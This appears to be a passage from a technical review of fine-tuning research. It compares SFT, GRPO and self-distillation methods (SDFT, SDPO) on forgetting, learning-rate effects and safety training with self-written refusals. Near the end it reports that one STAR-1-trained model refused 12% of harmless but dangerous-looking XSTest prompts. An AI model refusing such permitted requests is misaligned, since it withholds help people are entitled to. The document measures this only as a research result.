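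Thinking Machines ran SFT without a new task. It sampled Qwen3-32B's answers to general chat prompts and trained the same model on them, without filtering or altering them. The data came from the model's own distribution, so there was nothing new to learn. Yet SFT at every practical learning rate lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test, and the score did not recover before the learning rate had decayed to zero.

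The likely reason, as described earlier, is that the data stay still while the model moves. The average SFT update is zero when the answers come from the current model $\pi_\theta$:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A real batch only approximates this average. If the model begins half of its answers with "Sure", typically 44% to 56% of the answers in a batch of 64 will begin this way, and the update pushes the model towards the batch's share. After that update, the sum is no longer zero for the remaining stored answers. Thinking Machines suggests that the errors then build up over long answers, as they do when a model copies someone else's text.

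Fresh sampling alone would not fix this. If the model kept training on new, unscored samples of its own, the average update would be zero at every step, but nothing would reverse the random changes that had already happened. RL avoids this random drift because its reward favours some answers over others, and on-policy distillation avoids it because it has a teacher. The test shows that training a model on its own text can do harm, but Thinking Machines did not repeat it with samples redrawn as the model changed, which would have isolated the effect of freshness.

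*TMS* tracks the mismatch between a changing model and fixed training answers during SFT. It trains Qwen2.5-1.5B on the reference solutions to MATH, a set of competition math problems. The loss in this table is the average negative log-probability of those solutions. ARC-C, a test of school science, measures forgetting.

| Step | ARC-C accuracy | MATH accuracy | Loss, held-out problems | Loss, training problems |
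|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9 | 48.1 | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 500 | 59.1 | 52.5 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 52.3 | 56.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 49.5 | 61.2 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 45.2 | 62.4 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

After step 1,000, the model solves more problems but assigns less probability to the reference solutions for held-out problems. *TMS* takes this as a sign that training is forcing a rigid template on a model that has found other valid solutions. Its explanation for the forgetting fits the figures only partly, because 14.6 points of the 21.7-point drop in ARC-C score had occurred by step 1,000, while the held-out loss was still falling.

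In the same experiments, SFT narrowed the range of answers the model gave more than GRPO did. The two methods brought the model to nearly the same accuracy on MATH (62.4% with SFT and 63.5% with GRPO). But the entropy of its final answers, which is higher when repeated attempts give more varied results, fell from 2.45 to 0.85 with SFT and to 1.35 with GRPO. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the GRPO model solved 73.9% of the problems at least once, and the SFT model solved 66.0%.

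### Self-distillation from demonstrations

RL needs a way to score answers, and many developers have only examples of good ones. SDFT, the on-policy self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues, turns such demonstrations into training on the model's own rollouts. It works as follows:

1. Copy the model. One copy is the student and the other is the teacher.
2. Take a batch of questions, each with its demonstration.
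3. Have the student write one answer to each question without seeing the demonstration.
4. Show the teacher the question and the demonstration, and have it compute probabilities for every possible next token at each position of the student's answer.
5. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
6. Move the teacher's parameters a small way towards the student's, then return to step 2.

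The last step sets the teacher's parameters $\phi$ to $\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi$, where $\theta$ is the student's parameters and $\alpha$ is between 0.01 and 0.05. If the student stopped changing, a teacher with $\alpha = 0.02$ would cover half the distance to it in about 34 steps. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a teacher that never changed gave stable training but worse results, because it did not benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable.

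The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to compare SDFT with ordinary SFT on the demonstrations and with DFT, which reweights stored demonstrations to imitate on-policy data. Each table cell gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the average score on the six benchmarks used in *RL's Razor*. The model averaged 65.5 on those benchmarks before training.

| New task (starting accuracy) | SFT | DFT | SDFT |
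|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (32.1) | 66.2 / 53.4 | 54.8 / 60.2 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use (42.9) | 63.2 / 56.0 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medical questions (30.1) | 35.5 / 60.2 | 36.2 / 64.0 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned the most on every task and lost at most one point on average. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings for each method that did best on the new task. A milder SFT run might have forgotten less with slightly lower accuracy on the new task, but it would still have scored below SDFT there.

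The losses were uneven across the six benchmarks. After chemistry training with SFT, the instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 35.3, which accounts for more than half of the total loss. SDFT lowered the same score by 7.5 points, to 66.8, but the average fell by only one point because coding and one of the common-sense tests improved.

In a longer test, one model learned the three tasks in turn. With SDFT, it improved on each new task and maintained its performance on earlier ones, whereas with SFT, its performance on each task dropped soon after training moved on to the next. Developers who add successive rounds of safety or skill training face a similar situation, though three rounds is a short sequence.

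Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether SDFT needs on-policy rollouts or only a good teacher. On tool use, they had the teacher write answers in advance and trained the student on this fixed text, either with SFT or by matching the teacher's probabilities. Both versions did better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than SDFT. They compared only accuracy on tool use, so the result suggests that fresh rollouts help the student learn more, but doesn't show how much of SDFT's better retention comes from them.

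Another experiment is relevant to safety training, where SFT on short refusals badly damaged reasoning models. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes long chains of thought, learned the medical task from demonstrations without reasoning. SFT shortened its answers from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 on average and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, its answers averaged 4,180 tokens and its accuracy rose to 43.7%. In SDFT, the student learns from a teacher that still reasons at length, so short demonstrations don't teach it to reason briefly. If the same happens with refusals, self-distillation could avoid a large part of the safety tax in such models.

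SDFT has limits that matter for alignment as well. It did worse than SFT on chemistry with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which learned too little from the demonstrations in its prompt, but it beat SFT by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion. The student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for a teacher that has been given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss removed most of these phrases. SDFT also worked poorly when the desired behaviour was far from the model's habits, such as when it was used to teach a model to write chains of thought for the first time. Refusing a type of request that the model has always answered might be a change of that kind. Training took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long.

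### Self-distillation from feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, present SDPO, a related method that needs no demonstrations. The student generates several answers to a question, for example several programs for a coding problem, and the environment runs them. The teacher is a slowly changing copy of the same model. Its prompt contains a correct answer from the same group, if there is one, and the error message or failed test from the student's program. With this prompt, the teacher recomputes the probability of each token in the student's program, without writing a new one, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

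SDPO can be written as RL with a separate advantage for every possible token. For a token $v$ at position $t$, with feedback $f$, the advantage is

$$\ln\frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 60% to 10%, that token's advantage is $\ln(0.1/0.6) \approx -1.8$. GRPO would give every token of a failed program the same advantage. In one example, the model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was to leave out n. The teacher mainly lowered the probabilities of the few tokens that set the end of the range.

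Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, then tested it on instruction following, difficult chat requests, creative writing and academic knowledge. One of the methods they compared was SFT on a fixed set of correct answers that the starting model wrote with feedback in its prompt.

| Method | LiveCodeBench | Instruction following | Difficult requests | Creative writing | Knowledge | Average of the last four |
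|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |

SDPO gained the most on programming and lost the least on other tasks, 1.1 points compared with 1.7 for GRPO and 2.1 for SFT on stored answers. SDPO learned substantially more than the other two, but the differences in forgetting were small. SFT gained slightly more than GRPO, lost only 0.4 points more, and preserved instruction following better than either on-policy method. Most of SFT's loss was in creative writing.

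Training on the model's own stored answers therefore did far less damage here than in the Self-SFT runs of Chen and colleagues. The two experiments used different models, tasks and training settings, any of which could explain the difference. Still, fixed self-generated data do not always cause heavy forgetting, and sampling at every step does not always reduce it much.

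## Experiments that separate the data source from the learning rate and the loss

Most of the evidence that on-policy training causes less forgetting comes from comparing SFT with RL, but these methods differ in their loss and the density of their feedback as well as in the source of the training text. Researchers also tend to choose different learning rates for them, and the learning rate largely determines how far each update moves the parameters. When Joshi and colleagues reconstructed Chen and colleagues' training of Llama 3.1 8B as closely as they could, they used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for SFT, taken from the released training script, and $5\times10^{-6}$ for GRPO. For Llama 3.2 1B, the SFT rate was twenty times the GRPO rate.

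Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether large steps cause most of the forgetting. If so, a developer could avoid most of it by lowering the learning rate, without sampling fresh text from the model throughout training.

### Earlier comparisons with smaller steps

Joshi and colleagues repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, then reran SFT with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch, on the same data and for the same number of epochs. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, followed by the average drop on five other tests, in percentage points. The figures are averages of three runs.

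| Model and new task | SFT, high rate | SFT, low rate | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The lower learning rate removed at least four-fifths of the forgetting in every row. It also improved learning on MMLU, so the high rate was a poor setting for that task. But on instruction following, the lower rate reduced the gain by 4.4 points in the larger model and 1.6 in the smaller one.

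GRPO still has some advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where it forgot almost nothing and learned more on MMLU. The comparison also favours SFT, because the researchers searched for a good SFT setting but tried only one for GRPO. They left out the Countdown arithmetic puzzles because the released training answers contain no reasoning, so Chen and colleagues' SFT losses of 29 to 36 points on that task remain unexplained.

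The result was similar for tool use, in the setting that Shenfeld and colleagues used to test SDFT. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.2% on tool use and averaged 65.0 on six tests of earlier abilities.

| Training | Learning rate and batch size | Tool use | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | $5\times10^{-5}$, 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| SFT | $1\times10^{-5}$, 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| SDFT | $1\times10^{-5}$, 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 |

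The gentler SFT run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, which is one question on the 97-question test, and kept 9.27 more points of earlier ability. SDFT scored only about a point higher than the gentler run on each measure.

Joshi and colleagues also trained one model on chemistry and then on tool use. With SFT at the higher learning rate, the model reached 64.3% on tool use but forgot much of its chemistry. When they lowered the learning rate and batch size only in the tool-use stage, SFT preserved chemistry and general abilities about as well as SDFT did.

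*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general ability scores by 33.2 points on average. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores fell by about as much at the high learning rate but did not fall at the low one, so a loss of that size does not show how much SFT must reduce general ability.

### Tuning SFT and SDFT for both aims

Researchers usually pick the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues argue for picking the one with the largest gain on the new task minus the drop in performance elsewhere, which they call retention-aware tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry, tool use and questions from the US bar exam, trying seven learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ and three batch sizes. SDFT had twice as many runs as SFT because they also tried two speeds for updating its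 teacher. They averaged the drop in performance over nine kinds of earlier ability, two of which are safety tests.

| New task | SFT, gain / loss | SDFT, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

The two methods perform about equally on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, the model trained with SDFT learned more and forgot about half as much as the one trained with SFT. The same was true at 14 billion parameters, where SFT gained 19.9 points and lost 5.3, while SDFT gained 24.6 and lost 3.0. The difference in gains is larger if a developer limits forgetting. Among runs of the 7-billion-parameter model that lost at most 3 points, the best SFT run gained 7.3 points on the bar exam and the best SDFT run gained 18.5. So careful tuning doesn't always make up for off-policy training, at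 least on a task where learning a lot with SFT means forgetting a lot.

SDFT also needs tuning. When Joshi and colleagues chose the chemistry settings by the new-task score alone, SFT gained 2.2 more points and lost 7.1 more, while SDFT gained 1.3 more and lost 3.2 more. When they chose the bar exam settings the same way, SDFT gained 0.1 more points and lost 3.1 more.

SDFT's most consistent advantage is its tolerance of a badly chosen learning rate. On all three tasks, it had a wider range of learning rates than SFT between the onset of mild capability loss (more than 2 points) and catastrophic loss (more than 12). Even beyond that range, it did less damage than SFT, especially on tool use and the bar exam. This tolerance could protect abilities that developers don't check during tuning. SDFT used about 1.9 times as many training resources as SFT in these experiments, though tuning SFT properly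 also takes extra runs.

Joshi and colleagues suggest a way to keep the tuning cheap:

1. Start with the smallest batch and a learning rate in the middle of the list.
2. Train the model and measure its earlier abilities. If they have dropped by more than 2 points, search the lower rates, and otherwise the higher ones. Repeat until no rates are left to try.
3. Take the run with the best gain minus loss, and try a larger batch at the same rate. If that helps, search the rates again with the larger batch.

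This took four SFT runs per task instead of 21. It found the same settings as the full search for chemistry and tool use, and settings 2.7 points worse for the bar exam. The researchers could also replace the nine measures of earlier ability with three (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts) and still make the same choices, because the model's losses on different abilities tended to rise and fall together. A loss in an ability that behaves differently from the rest could still go undetected.

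### Tests that require written answers

Joshi and colleagues found most of the forgetting in tests where the model has to write its answer. At the highest learning rate, average scores on instruction following, coding, mathematics and the two safety tests fell by about 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and method. Scores on tests with fixed answer options, such as MMLU, fell by 3 to 8 points.

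Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats to find out whether the model has lost knowledge or only the ability to write a suitable answer. Their bar-exam results suggest that written answers can fail in more than one way. SFT lowered the mathematics score by about 19 points, while SDFT, which trains on-policy, lowered it by only 2. Both methods lowered the instruction-following score by about 23 points.

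Multiple-choice tests could therefore miss most of the alignment tax. Refusing a harmful request is also a written answer, so it is among the abilities most at risk when developers later train a safe model on something else.

### What the earlier sweeps had already covered

*RL's Razor*, whose results Joshi and colleagues question, did vary the learning rate. Its curves use the best of many runs, so one badly chosen setting can't explain them. Joshi and colleagues found little forgetting on tool use and MMLU at $10^{-5}$, the lowest SFT learning rate in that sweep, so the sweep probably included some runs that caused little forgetting.

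The two papers' results also agree more than their conclusions do. Joshi and colleagues also found that SFT quickly eroded old abilities as accuracy on the new task got high, but in their larger models the drop began closer to the maximum gain. *RL's Razor* used a 3-billion-parameter model, and its SFT runs caused the sharpest forgetting when the new task was mathematics, which Joshi and colleagues did not try as a new task. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Joshi and colleagues' SFT runs at low learning rates caused more forgetting at 1 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

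Chen and colleagues tried a learning rate ten times lower and found that the model fell short of the target accuracy even after ten epochs. Joshi and colleagues partly confirm this. A third epoch at a low rate added only a little to the gain, and their low-rate run on instruction following fell short of the high-rate one. On MMLU, however, the low rate did better, possibly because of the batch size. With 10,000 examples, two epochs in batches of 16 make 1,250 updates, while ten epochs in batches of 128 make about 780. If Chen and colleagues cut the rate in their released script to a tenth and kept the batch size at 128, their model received fewer updates than Joshi and colleagues' model, and each update was about half as large.

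What counts as a low learning rate also varies between studies. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on calculations from patient notes and on matching products to shopping searches. They got the best balance at about $10^{-6}$ and describe $5\times10^{-6}$, one of Joshi and colleagues' gentle settings, as relatively large. In some cases the low rate did not remove all the forgetting, and in others it noticeably reduced the gain from training. The safe range evidently depends on the model, the data and the batch size, so a developer has to find it by testing.

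### Changing only who writes the text

A lower learning rate narrows the gap between SFT and on-policy methods, but SFT and SDFT still use different loss functions. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar separately varied the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate.

The researchers distilled a teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had first trained on the task, into a student, Llama 3.2 1B. The teacher wrote the answers in off-policy runs, and the student wrote them in on-policy runs. In both cases the loss compared the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, so the researchers could use either direction of the KL divergence with either data source. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and arithmetic puzzles with three numbers, and the researchers trained each combination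 three times.

At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the student's average score on seven other tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At $5\times10^{-5}$, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the text made little difference at either rate. In a finer sweep on the arithmetic puzzles, off-policy training caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy training in nearly every comparison at the same rate.

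With forward KL, accuracy on the new tasks stayed between 71% and 73% for both data sources and both learning rates, so differences in how well the models learned those tasks don't explain the result. The low rate prevented most of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy on the new tasks. Because nothing else changed when the data source did, the experiment is better evidence about the source's effect than any comparison of SFT with RL.

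The researchers also tried text from between the two models, and a little beyond them. They sampled each token $v$ from

$$\pi_\lambda(v) \propto \pi_S(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\,\pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2},$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. At $\lambda=-1$ this is the teacher's text, at $\lambda=1$ it is the student's, and at $\lambda=0$ both models count equally. Forgetting changed far less along this scale than it did between learning rates. In a single run of each setting with a Qwen student, text that favoured the student led to more forgetting at the high rate, the opposite of what the on-policy account predicts.

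The order of the KL divergence mattered more for learning. The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's score for a token $v$ is

$$\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v) \quad\text{for forward KL,}\qquad \pi_S(v)\left[\ln\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-D\right] \quad\text{for reverse KL,}$$

where $D$ is the reverse KL at that position. Suppose the student refuses the burglary prompt once in a thousand attempts and the teacher refuses 99% of the time, and treat refusing and complying as two tokens. Forward KL pushes up the refusal score with a strength of 0.99. Reverse KL pushes with a strength of only about 0.01, because it weights each token by how often the student already produces it. Reverse KL can therefore struggle to teach a behaviour that the student almost never shows. On the reasoning tasks it was also much more sensitive to the learning rate, with average accuracy ranging from 35% to 72%.

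On-policy text did help in other ways. Students trained on their own rollouts did better on harder puzzles with four numbers, although the advantage did not reliably last through later RL. In another test, the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish. The student kept answering in English when it trained on its own text with reverse KL, but switched almost entirely to Spanish under the other three combinations of data source and loss. A safety instruction in a teacher's prompt might also change the teacher's style, so this result could matter for self-distillation even if the data source has little effect on forgetting.

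The study covered a narrow range of conditions. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the teachers' answers in the main tasks averaged 94 to 135 tokens. In a mathematics test with answers averaging 622 tokens, the high learning rate again lowered general scores, from about 41 to between 34 and 36, regardless of the data source. Students trained on-policy with reverse KL learned the most in that test, but the researchers ran each setting only once. The teachers also came from the same model family as the students, so their text may suit the students better than human-written text would. Finally, the researchers did not test training on a fixed set of the student's own answers.

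### Why large steps damage other abilities

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) used data closer to alignment training. They trained four 1-billion-parameter models on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training assistants to be helpful and harmless, and compared runs at the same training loss. The runs with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Training loss is only a rough stand-in for the alignment gain, since a model can imitate helpful conversations without behaving better elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that the learning rate affects the alignment tax and not only the forgetting that follows training on chemistry.

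To explain it, they measured how far training had rotated the directions in which the model's internal activations mostly lie. At the same training loss, higher learning rates produced more rotation. Along individual updates early in training, rotation grew roughly in proportion to step size, while the improvement in the loss levelled off.

As a made-up example, suppose a full step rotates the activations by 1 degree and lowers the loss by 1 unit, while half a step rotates them by 0.5 degrees and lowers the loss by 0.75 units. The half step rotates the activations by 0.67 degrees per unit of improvement, compared with 1 degree for the full step. A model trained with full steps will therefore have activations that have rotated further than those of a model trained with half steps by the time both have lowered the loss by the same amount.

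Rofin and colleagues also argue that decaying the learning rate during pretraining leaves a model in a region where the loss has higher curvature, which makes later forgetting worse. The same fine-tuning learning rate might then cause little forgetting in one pretrained model and much more in another of the same size.

Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. For a required improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, and under some simplifying assumptions, they bound the loss of general performance by

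$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ here is the size of each step in the model's probabilities, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps reduce the second term but not the first. The bound is a maximum, so it doesn't prove that any forgetting must remain, but it is consistent with their finding that a low rate sometimes leaves some.

Both constants depend mainly on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Such tokens appear when the model lacks knowledge or the training text is in an unfamiliar style. Lin and colleagues also derive the largest step that keeps forgetting within a fixed limit. It is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of these unlikely tokens per example, so a dataset with a quarter as many of them would allow steps twice as large. In their experiments, training on bare labels did allow higher learning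 rates than training on labels with written reasoning.

By this argument, the source of the text may matter. A model's own answers contain few tokens to which it assigns low probability, so training on them should tolerate larger steps, and SDFT did tolerate a wider range of learning rates than SFT. But the students in Piskorz and colleagues' study forgot just as much at the high rate when they generated the text themselves. The reason may be that their teachers' predictions were so different from their own. At the start of on-policy training, the student gave its own tokens an average probability of about 80%, while the teacher gave them about 20%. An SDFT teacher is a copy of the student and usually stays much closer to it. If this explanation is right, a target near the model's current behaviour protects old abilities, and having the model generate the text is only one way to get such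 a target.

Developers can also apply this idea to off-policy text. Lin and colleagues' method, TALR, gives unlikely tokens less weight in the SFT loss. Across three models trained on medical calculations at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, TALR raised the average general score from 69.2 to 71.7 but lowered the score on the new task from 53.4 to 50.1, so it gained some retention by learning less of the task.

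### When self-distillation forgets more than RL

Models trained on their own outputs can also forget heavily. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. They compared GRPO with SDPO, which also samples from the current model but gives feedback on every token. The table shows the average score on ten tests covering the four trained subjects, logic and general knowledge.

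| Latest stage | GRPO | SDPO, fixed teacher | SDPO, moving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | 0.05 |
| Coding | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.02 |

With a fixed teacher, SDPO at first learned faster than GRPO. It raised the competition mathematics score from 32.7 to 56.4, compared with 44.7 for GRPO, but the score fell to 34.4 by the end of training. The tool-use score fell from 48.5 to 37.4 during the stage meant to teach tool use, then to 9.9 after the coding stage. With a moving teacher, the model stopped working altogether in the third stage.

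The moving teacher's parameters shifted 5% of the way towards the student's at every step. The collapsed model endlessly repeated the formatting command that puts a box around a final answer. Wang and colleagues explain this as a loop between teacher and student:

1. In the mathematics and science stages, the prompts ask for a boxed final answer, so the student writes the command very often.
2. The teacher moves towards the student and comes to expect the command as well.
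3. In the tool-use stage, which needs a different format, the student still writes the command. The teacher reads that text and gives the command a high probability.
4. The update makes the student more likely to write it, and the teacher then moves towards the changed student.

During the collapse, the divergence between teacher and student fell sharply. Both models assigned similar probabilities to useless text, so the loss no longer corrected the student. An ordinary RL reward would still have scored those answers as wrong.

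Results from some variations of the training support this explanation. When the researchers left a random 75% of tokens out of the loss, the average after the third stage was 23.5 instead of 0.05. Putting coding third avoided the complete collapse, although the tool-use score still fell to 0.7. In training on mathematics alone, the researchers also held the teacher fixed for ten steps at a time, then moved it 40% of the way to the student. This is about the same overall speed as moving it 5% at every step, but it raised the average on five tests from 65.3 to 71.8. Changing the target at every step therefore did harm even without a sequence of tasks.

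Feedback on every token can also damage reasoning. When Wang and colleagues applied the loss to the model's chain of thought as well as its final response, the competition mathematics score after mathematics training fell from 56.4 to 38.1 with the fixed teacher, and from 34.4 to 8.1 with the moving one. Long chains of thought contain false starts and repeated checks that have little to do with whether the answer is right, and the loss trains the student to copy the teacher on all of them. In the tool-use task, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format, applying the loss to the reasoning mostly improved scores on tool-use tests.

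These results seem to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' sequence of three tasks, in which the model trained with SDFT retained what it had learned. One difference is that an SDFT teacher is given an expert's demonstration, while the SDPO teacher here was given a correct answer that the model itself had produced. A demonstration stays the same however far the model drifts, so it may keep the feedback loop from amplifying that drift. The models, tasks and settings also differed, and no experiment has isolated the effect of what the teacher is given. Not every model collapsed under SDPO. With the fixed teacher, Olmo-3-7B-Think finished the same four stages at an average of 45.6, close to its starting average of 46.0, though GRPO brought it to 59.9.

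The comparison between SDPO and GRPO also has the flaw that Joshi and colleagues found in work on SFT. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 32 questions per batch for SDPO, and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 8 questions per batch for GRPO. The tenfold difference in learning rate could account for much of SDPO's extra forgetting, but not for the difference between the fixed and moving teachers, which used the same rate.

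## Safety training on fixed data the model wrote itself

Most of the experiments so far taught models skills such as chemistry or tool use, where a developer can sample the model's answers and keep the correct ones. Safety data is harder to collect this way, because a model that needs safety training often complies with harmful prompts. A developer can instead have the model restate someone else's refusals in its own words, or instruct it to refuse. Either way, the developer collects the answers once and then runs SFT on them.

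### Restating someone else's answers

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, developed the rewriting method for ordinary skills. They called it SDFT, an abbreviation that Shenfeld and colleagues later gave to a different method, so "self-rewriting" is a clearer name. It has three steps:

1. Show the model a question with its reference answer, and ask for a response in its own words with the reference as a guide.
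2. In mathematics, compare the final answer with the reference. If they differ, keep the original text.
3. Run SFT on the resulting answers, with only the question in the prompt.

With Llama-2-7b-chat, training on answers the model had rewritten itself reduced forgetting and usually taught the new task at least as well as training on the original answers. SFT on the original answers in a tool-use dataset raised the tool-use score from 19.6 to 34.8 but lowered mathematics from 29.4 to 21.5 and coding from 13.4 to 9.8. SFT on the rewritten answers raised tool use to 36.6 and coding to 15.2, and left mathematics almost unchanged at 29.1. Rewriting helped less when the new task was coding, where the tool-use score fell to 3.6 with the original answers and 8.0 with the rewritten ones.

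Yang and colleagues trained the model on things other than safety and measured how much of its existing safety survived, which is the reverse of the alignment tax. In the table, "safe" is the percentage of answers that were safe when harmful prompts included an added string designed to defeat refusals. "Preferred" is how often a judge preferred the model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model. The starting model scored 88.9 on "safe" and 66.0 on "preferred".

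| Training data | Safe, original answers | Safe, rewritten | Preferred, original answers | Preferred, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 87.3 | 94.4 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Arithmetic problems | 54.8 | 65.6 | 23.4 | 66.7 |
| Coding | 83.7 | 88.7 | 76.5 | 76.1 |
| Alpaca (mixed instructions) | 52.7 | 86.2 | 27.6 | 65.1 |
| LIMA (mixed instructions) | 58.1 | 78.1 | 41.3 | 59.4 |

Rewriting helped preserve safety in every row of the table, but after training on the arithmetic problems, the model still scored 23 points lower on safety than before. The safety figures are rough because Yang and colleagues judged the answers by matching keywords.

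Rewriting did less well in a later paper, *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), which trained two models on Python or mathematics problems. Rewriting again reduced forgetting, but in three of the four cases it lowered the model's score on the training task, by 5% to 29% of the starting score. SFT on the original answers lowered that score in all four cases. Only training on the model's own correct answers, selected from up to 32 attempts per problem, raised it every time. Rewriting may therefore have reduced forgetting partly because the model learned nothing useful.

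### Refusals the model writes itself

Self-rewriting needs a good answer to start from. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with the refusal instruction and Llama-Guard filter described earlier. It uses harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain without the dataset's answers. The starting model writes one answer to each prompt, including its chain of thought. Each harmful prompt follows the instruction "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." Harmless prompts have no added text. The model is then trained with SFT for three epochs on the answers that pass the filter, with the instruction removed from the prompts.

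The filter removed few answers. It rejected 0.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmful prompts and 12.9% of those from the weakest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1.

The table compares ThinkSafe with SFT on two datasets that larger models wrote. Each cell gives the average percentage of harmful answers on three sets of harmful prompts, followed by the average score on four math and science tests.

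| Starting model | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6 / 45.0 | 60.4 / 39.9 | 48.4 / 41.7 | 37.4 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 / 64.9 | 49.6 / 60.9 | 30.6 / 65.0 | 22.5 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 / 74.5 | 41.5 / 73.9 | 24.9 / 74.6 | 5.8 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 76.1 | 38.9 / 78.7 | 18.3 / 78.6 | 5.6 / 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.0 / 53.8 | 61.0 / 53.5 | 63.1 / 52.2 | 55.9 / 57.3 |
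| R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 / 69.2 | 50.5 / 69.3 | 49.9 / 68.2 | 39.2 / 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 / 67.7 | 44.4 / 64.1 | 14.1 / 64.5 | 24.9 / 67.6 |

ThinkSafe made every model safer and never lowered reasoning scores by more than a point. SafeChain is the closest comparison because it used the same prompts and number of epochs. ThinkSafe's models were safer than SafeChain's in all seven comparisons and reasoned better in six. But SafeChain is a weak baseline, because it made three of the Qwen models more harmful.

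The comparison with STAR-1 is less clear. In two of the Qwen models, STAR-1 preserved reasoning slightly better but improved safety less. In the last row, it improved safety much more, but reasoning fell by 3.2 points and the model refused 12% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The model trained with ThinkSafe refused 1.6%.

These losses are small for every dataset, which suggests that the training itself changed the models little. Lee and colleagues used LoRA for all the methods. Training on DirectRefusal lowered the score of Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model by 30.9 points, but it lowered none of Lee and colleagues' models' scores by more than 4.7. When Fu and colleagues reran ThinkSafe and trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, average scores on a somewhat different set of reasoning and coding tests fell in all five models,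 by 0.7 to 7.4 points.

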